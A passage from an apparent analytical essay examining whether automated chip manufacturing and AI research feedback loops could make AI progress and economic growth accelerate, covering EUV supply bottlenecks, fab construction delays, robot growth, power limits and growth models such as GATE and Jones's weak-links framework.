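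These figures are for the whole economy, and chip production could grow more slowly. The tables of purchases separate semiconductors from other electronics, but the equipment data cover only about 70 broad industries. The calculation therefore assigns fabs the average equipment level for all computer and electronics manufacturing. Suppose fabs need $2 of equipment for every dollar of yearly output, other electronics plants need 20 cents, and each group makes half the industry's output. The average is $1.10, so the calculation would give fabs just over half the equipment they need.

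EUV machines are even harder to find in the tables, because ASML and Zeiss don't appear as separate sectors. The main calculation describes an economy with no trade, although every EUV machine comes from the Netherlands. In effect, it assumes that Americans could make whatever they now import, using the methods of the most similar American industry. It also sets no limit on the output of a product that only one company knows how to make.

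Averages can also hide the slowest supplier. Suppose a fab needs ten kinds of tool, which all cost the same. Nine of the toolmakers can double their output in a year, and the tenth needs three years. After one year, the total value of tools produced has risen by 93 per cent, which is the growth an input-output table would record if it put all ten toolmakers in one sector. But the tenth toolmaker has increased its output by only 26 per cent, so the number of complete sets has also risen by only 26 per cent.

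A reader of the series suggested that advanced chips might become the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long waits by building more capacity at once. But he said he had not looked into it in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. His reply is fairly convincing for the economy as a whole, because robots could do a lot of useful work with older chips. It is weaker for the revenue–compute loop, which depends on advanced chips.

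*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that ASML's specialised suppliers would limit output even if AI did all the engineering in the chip industry. It assumes there are no humanoid robots, so people still do the physical work. Robots would remove the shortage of people at ASML and Zeiss, but the companies would still have to build factories, make the mirrors and test the machines.

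### Building many fabs at once

Binder's point about building more capacity can be checked with a formula from his series. Suppose equipment produces new equipment worth *a* times its own value each year, and the new equipment starts work after *L* years. If nothing wears out, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *a*·e^(−*gL*). The table gives the resulting doubling times.

| Wait before new equipment starts work | Equipment makes its own worth each year | Equipment makes ten times its own worth |
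|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 0.07 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |
| 4 years | 2.3 years | 1.0 year |

An industry can double in less time than it takes to build a factory if it has enough of them under construction at once. If each fab takes four years to build and the industry doubles every 2.3 years, there would be about 230 fabs under construction for every 100 in operation. Those sites would all need materials and tools long before they produced any chips.

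If new equipment could be used immediately, making it ten times as productive would make growth ten times as fast. With a four-year wait, the same improvement only cuts the doubling time from 2.3 years to one. Better tools invented by AI would therefore speed up growth much more if AI also found a way to build and test them sooner.

For chips, the wait includes the time needed to expand every factory that has to grow first. If Zeiss needs two years to build a mirror plant, ASML needs another year to make the machines, and a fab needs a year to install and adjust them, the first additional chips arrive after four years, though some of this work can overlap. Binder assumes that AI would shorten the wait further by cutting production and commissioning times for most goods to about a third and removing permit delays. He also leaves out the time customers now spend in a queue, reasoning that queues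 are a sign of too little capacity. That makes sense once the industry has expanded, but customers would still have to queue in the first few years.

Today's industry is already growing at a similar pace with people doing most of the physical work. ASML plans to expand capacity by 30 per cent a year, which would double it in 2.6 years. Full automation might therefore make little difference to the number of EUV machines at first. It would matter more later, when a human-run industry had trouble finding enough people to keep growing at that pace.

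### Twice the robots

Forethought gives a reason to expect chip production to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which keeps the growth rate constant. Any improvement in how robots work makes the next doubling faster. For example, if each doubling made production 10 per cent more efficient and the first took 12 months, the sixth would take about seven and a half months.

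*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument for the whole set of factories that produces AI and robots. It predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots, although AI could design the robots and manage the people.

The argument works only if every input doubles. Twice as many robots can't make twice as many chips with the same number of EUV machines, and raw materials may become harder to extract. Forethought replies that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcer materials. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows mathematically that growth can stop accelerating once the economy can no longer expand a particular input by reinvesting its output. But robots could eventually build another plant to make mirrors for EUV machines, so a shortage of these machines would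 delay growth without permanently limiting it.

Forethought estimates a very roughly 80 per cent chance that the chip production loop could sustain acceleration by itself, and about a 65 per cent chance for the chip technology loop.

The 65 per cent estimate is based on historical data. Each doubling of research effort has led to about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. Counting only the thinking part of research reduces this to about three. Forethought then doubles it to six, because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI researchers. It cuts the result to four because the easiest discoveries come first. Anything above one would mean acceleration, but the probability is still only 65 per cent, mainly because some experts think that today's chip technology is close to its physical limits.

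Including the software loop raises the combined probability to about 75 per cent without the chip production loop and 90 per cent with it. All these numbers are judgements, and the loops could fail together. For example, both hardware loops would weaken if more compute stopped making AI more capable.

Forethought also sets aside obstacles that people might create, such as regulation, cultural resistance and war, and says that the overall chance of acceleration is lower once these are counted. Binder thinks such obstacles would be hard to maintain, because if one country banned the robots, another would build them and become far richer. While one Dutch company makes all the EUV machines, this argument applies less to advanced chips than to robot factories, which could be built almost anywhere. The governments that already keep EUV machines out of China could also slow an automated chip industry,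 at least until someone else learned to make the machines.

### How fast robots multiply now

The number of industrial robots in the world's factories grew by 9 per cent in 2025, to five million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The total took nearly seven years to double, and at 9 per cent a year it would take eight to double again.

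These figures measure demand for robots that can do only a few jobs, not how fast robots could copy themselves, because people still build the factories and decide what to buy. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If such a robot were on sale, companies would order as many as they could get.

They couldn't all have one at once. Binder's model of the transition has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. He compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 million to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. Even the low end is about eight times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

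### Young fabs and a growing power bill

A new fab produces many faulty chips until its engineers have adjusted every step. Robots could make the adjustments, but each trial would still take as long as a wafer takes to go through the process. These early faults matter more when the industry grows faster, because more of its capacity is new. If capacity doubles every year, half of it is always less than a year old. Suppose 55 per cent of chips work in a fab's first year and 80 per cent after that. An industry that doubles every year would then get 16 per cent fewer working chips than if all its fabs were mature. One that doubles every six years would get 3 per cent fewer.

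Electricity would become a problem more gradually. Suppose AI chips use 2 per cent of the world's electricity and their total power use doubles every year, while generation follows Binder's timetable, doubling in four years and again in the next two. AI would use 16 per cent of the supply after four years and 32 per cent after six. If generation then kept doubling every two years, AI would need 64 per cent after eight years and more than the whole supply after ten. More efficient chips could do more work with the same power, but the number of chips could not keep doubling faster than the power supply for long.

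Full automation would remove the need to find more workers each time the industry expands. Binder thinks that even if people still did one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before the industry ran out of workers. This assumes that people freed from the other tasks can learn the remaining one, which might take years of training if that task were making EUV mirrors.

Removing the need for human labour would help only a little with the next doubling of chip production, but much more after ten doublings. With the same number of employees per machine, ASML would have to grow from 44,000 employees to 88,000 to double its output, which is difficult but possible. Ten doublings would multiply its output by about a thousand and require about 44 million employees, more than twice the population of the Netherlands.

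## What growth models say about the whole loop

Economists have begun to build mathematical models that each link AI, revenue, chips and research. They can use these to work out whether AI progress would speed up without new outside money or more human researchers. The models are less useful for judging what happens in chip factories, because in the three main ones, money turns into chips with no delay.

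### Three routes back to a better AI

Cunningham and colleagues follow a small improvement in AI capabilities along three routes:

- **Core research loop.** A more capable AI finds better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable.
- **Indirect economic loop.** A more capable AI earns more, and the money buys compute and data for training.
- **Direct economic loop.** The money buys compute for research, both to run experiments and to run AI researchers, and they find better algorithms.

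AI progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the three loops add up to more than 1. With the notation simplified, the condition is:

r × c + y × (t + d) + y × c × (x + k) > 1

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| r | How strongly algorithmic progress responds to AI capability |
| c | How strongly capability responds to better algorithms |
| y | How strongly revenue responds to capability |
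| t and d | How strongly capability responds to training compute and to data |
| x and k | How strongly algorithmic progress responds to compute for experiments and for AI researchers |

All of these are elasticities. The values of r, x and k also account for discoveries getting harder. For algorithms to keep improving by the same percentage each year, the size of the yearly improvement has to grow in proportion to how good the algorithms already are. If 1 per cent better algorithms raise the yearly improvement by only 0.2 per cent on their own, the loops have to supply the other 0.8 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide the raw responses by 0.8 here.

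The indirect loop could accelerate progress even without better algorithms if revenue responded strongly enough to capability, because revenue from each AI would pay for a larger training run than the last.

Revenue here can mean one company's income or the whole economy's output. The formula assumes that 1 per cent more revenue buys 1 per cent more new compute, which is reasonable for a single developer because it can outbid others without raising the price much. But when all developers earn more at once and the fabs are full, most of the extra money goes on higher prices.

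### A research loop of about 0.6

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers only on the core research loop. They estimate its strength by multiplying three quantities.

The first is the return to research. They set it to 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. The second is how much capability improves with better algorithms. They assume it improves as much as it does with more training compute, which is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase.

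The third factor is how much each additional point raises research effort. The product exceeds 1 only if this factor is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9 per cent a point. In February 2025 the benefit was close to zero. Anthropic's models had since gained 16 points, and its staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The estimate spreads that fourfold gain evenly over the 16 points, with compounding.

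Multiplying their figures gives a core loop of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. The economic loops would have to add about 0.4 for AI progress to accelerate by itself. They don't report either result themselves, and they give no estimate for the economic loops.

The 0.6 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they cite estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The lowest estimate is for small training runs, and the corresponding estimate for the largest runs is 2.5-fold. The table shows how strong the core loop is under different assumptions, with research inputs still tripling every year.

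| Yearly improvement in algorithms | AI has doubled research effort | AI has quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The bottom right-hand figure exceeds the threshold even without a contribution from revenue. But if algorithms now improve tenfold a year, research inputs have probably been growing faster too, which would lower the figure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

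An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Suppose AI made researchers 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16. The later points would then be worth about 14 per cent each, and the core loop would have reached 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, so the loop may be closer to the threshold now than the average implies.

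### What revenue would have to add

If the missing 0.4 came entirely from larger training runs, each point on the index would have to raise revenue from the same amount of compute by about 6 per cent, because 0.06 × 6.5 is about 0.4. Compute is held fixed because the formula counts additional chips separately.

Anthropic's figures give a rough upper limit. Its yearly revenue per megawatt, across all its compute, rose from about $5 million to $16 million in the first ten months of 2026. If its models gained a point a month, roughly their pace since early 2025, revenue per megawatt rose by about 12 per cent for each point. The next table combines this figure with the core loop of 0.6. Its percentages for chips come from the earlier invented example, which covered full fabs and fabs with time to expand.

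| Who earns more | New chips from 10% more revenue | Training-compute loop | With the core loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| All developers, with five years to build fabs | 8% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| All developers, with full fabs | 2.5% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Some of that revenue growth had other causes, notably newer chips that did more work per megawatt. If better models caused half of the growth, the last column would fall to about 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. The loop could then be near the threshold for one successful developer but still below it for the industry as a whole, because some of that developer's new chips would otherwise have gone to its rivals.

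The direct economic loop may add less. METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. On that task, a developer would gain little by spending more on the same agents, but it might gain more by paying for larger experiments.

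### Fab work and hardware research

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues divide the economy into general production and three kinds of research. AI has taken over a share *f* of the tasks in each. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating, when:

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

Here f_Y is the automated share of general production, f_S of software research, f_H of hardware research and f_A of research into all other technology. The multipliers reflect how much each activity adds to the loop. Hardware research has a multiplier of 5 because each doubling of effort has historically led to roughly five doublings in the computation a dollar buys.

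One way to read the formula is to start with a 1 per cent increase in the world's AI workforce, through more chips, better chips or better algorithms. Software research then improves algorithms by f_S per cent and hardware research improves chips by 5f_H per cent. General production and other technology raise output, which pays for more chips. If these gains add up to more than the original 1 per cent, growth accelerates.

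| What AI has taken over | f_Y | f_S | 5f_H | 0.53f_A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |
| 13% of everything | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.07 | About 1 |
| 17% of software and hardware research | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| All general production | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

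In the first case, a 1 per cent increase leads to a further increase of 1.33 per cent after one pass through the loop. Davidson and colleagues simulated this case with the model fitted to trends in AI progress. Within six years, simulated output became infinite, which they call a singularity.

Automating software research alone only reaches the threshold for accelerating growth, so whether growth accelerates depends on small amounts of automation elsewhere. Hardware research contributes three-quarters of the additional 0.33. The result is also sensitive to the returns to software research. If the multiplier on f_S were 0.6 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.93 and growth would not accelerate.

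Work in fabs counts as general production (f_Y), which has a fifth of the weight of hardware research (f_H). A technician who repairs an etching machine counts towards f_Y, while an engineer who develops a new etching process counts towards f_H. Fabs are also a tiny part of general production. If chip factories and their suppliers accounted for half a per cent of the world's work, automating every job in them would add 0.005 to the sum, the same as automating one-thousandth of hardware research.

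This is poor evidence that fab labour doesn't matter. In the model, part of each year's output becomes chips without anyone having to build fabs first, so a shortage of installers like the one in Arizona can't delay them. The model also lets a better chip design raise computing power without anyone having to get a fab to produce it reliably.

The same caution applies to the six-year figure. Ord's result about generation times rules out infinite output if each turn of the loop takes at least some minimum time, and building a fab takes years. Davidson and colleagues also call the investment rates in their simulation unrealistic. The formula is more useful for comparing kinds of automation than for predicting a date, and it gives AI developers a strong reason to work on chip research before chip factories.

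### A planner with $25 trillion to spend

Epoch AI's GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the whole world economy over time. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides it into three modules:

1. The AI development module turns spending on chips, fabs, data centres and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. The automation module turns effective compute into AI workers. More training compute lets AI do more kinds of task, and more inference compute runs more workers at once.
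3. The macroeconomic module combines people, AI workers and machines to produce output, part of which pays for more compute.

An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment so as to give people the best consumption over time.

The share of tasks AI can do rises by the same amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor. Suppose AI began to take over new tasks after a training run of 10³⁰ operations and could do every task after one of 10³⁶. Each tenfold increase in between would then automate a sixth of the tasks. On this scale, repairing an EUV machine is a task like any other, and AI needs no robot to do it.

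GATE does make rapid expansion expensive. If the planner adds a quantity of new computing power equal to x times the existing stock in a year, the average cost is higher than for slow expansion by a factor of:

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

The parameter *a* sets how soon costs start rising, and χ sets how steeply they rise. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2. The table uses a = 1 year and χ = 3 for illustration.

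| Computing power added in a year | Average cost, compared with slow expansion |
|---|---|
| Half the existing stock | 1.6 times |
| The same as the existing stock | 2.3 times |
| Twice the existing stock | 4.3 times |

The paper justifies these costs partly by the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a fab and start production, but the model leaves out the delay itself. Its planner can get chips at once by paying enough, whereas a real buyer has to wait for ASML's machines at any price. GATE also limits compute in other ways. About 30 per cent of the stock is lost each year to wear and obsolescence, and the total is capped by how much heat the Earth can shed.

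Even with these costs, the planner's investment in compute may exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025, according to Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025). Most of the spending comes before AI has earned much. The economy then grows at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3 per cent a year while AI takes over more tasks.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports results from GATE, which Potlogea and Ho helped to build. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. For growth to exceed 30 per cent a year, AI must be able to do 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

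They then made the model more pessimistic in three ways at once. Research brought much less benefit to whoever paid for it, investors thought there was an even chance that automation would stop at 30 per cent of tasks, and workers could never switch tasks. The economy still grew by 12 per cent a year once AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and growth became explosive near full automation.

GATE, however, puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, far above actual AI capital spending, which was only about $1 trillion even in 2026. The model's planner invests so much because AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even a few years sooner is worth a great deal. Making research less rewarding and investors less certain in the model cut the initial investment only from 24 to 15 per cent of world output.

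Potlogea and Ho suggest that the real world may be investing too little, or that investors may know something the model leaves out. The second explanation is plausible because the model's planner needs no robots and never has to wait for a fab to be built. The planner also counts the benefits to everyone, while a real AI company keeps only part of what its customers gain. Epoch AI warns against treating the results as precise predictions. GATE also leaves out some effects that would favour more investment, such as AI improving technology outside AI itself.

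### The tasks that hold back the rest

The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks the last tasks AI can't do will delay the largest gains. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that a computer can invert a matrix extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links because total output depends on the scarcest of them.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When it is one half, tasks combine like the stages of a journey, where making one stage instantaneous saves only the time that stage used to take. The table shows how far output could rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited quantities, assuming all tasks started out equally important.

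| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Workers stay in their old tasks | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Nearly all the gain from automation comes when AI takes over the last tasks. An economy with unlimited AI for half its work could grow to four times its original output, but no further unless AI took over more tasks or people became more productive at the rest.

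Jones and Tonetti tested this idea against American history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, with existing machines still improving, the private economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from giving machines more kinds of work rather than improving them at the work they already did.

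In their first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In their second, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both because the model includes a loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but incomes become infinite only when the last weak links are gone.

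The numbers are preliminary. For the historical ones, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks American industries had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". Estimates of this kind can also change quickly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become visible only after 2100.

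Other economists broadly expect the same. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's essay and accepts that AI itself will keep improving very fast.

### Automating tasks before they run short

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an acceleration if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

In the table's simpler case, where workers stay in their old tasks, output can reach at most its original level divided by the share of tasks that people still do. For growth to keep accelerating, that share has to shrink by a larger percentage each year. If AI took over another 10 per cent of the original tasks every year, the limit on output would rise by 11 per cent in the first year, 25 per cent in the sixth and 100 per cent in the ninth. If AI instead took over 10 per cent of the *remaining* tasks every year, the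 limit would rise by 11 per cent every year and growth could not keep accelerating. If automation stopped at 95 per cent of tasks, output could never pass 20 times its original level.

GATE has weak links too, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. When AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, total work done can rise at most about 2.5-fold, even with unlimited AI workers and with people free to change tasks. Growth of 20 per cent a year would reach that limit in five years. GATE keeps growing after that because AI keeps learning new tasks, and does so quickly because the planner pays for so much compute.

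So GATE differs from Jones and Tonetti mostly on the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, reports that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then because automation will come sooner.

Fast automation of programming is plausible on the evidence of 2026. Fast automation of physical work is much less certain, since robots had only begun to do a few narrow jobs reliably. A model that uses the same automation schedule for both will probably be too slow for programming or too fast for physical work.

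Labour is a small share of the cost of making chips, but it could still limit how far production grows. TSMC's employees account for 15.4 per cent of its manufacturing costs, so 1 per cent more labour would add only about 0.15 per cent to output. But if TSMC had unlimited machines and materials and no additional labour, its output could rise at most 6.5-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one half. If labour's share were 2 per cent, as in TechInsights' model of wafer costs, the limit would be 50-fold. Even then, a lack of additional fab labour could prevent a sixth doubling of chip production, despite having little effect on the next one.
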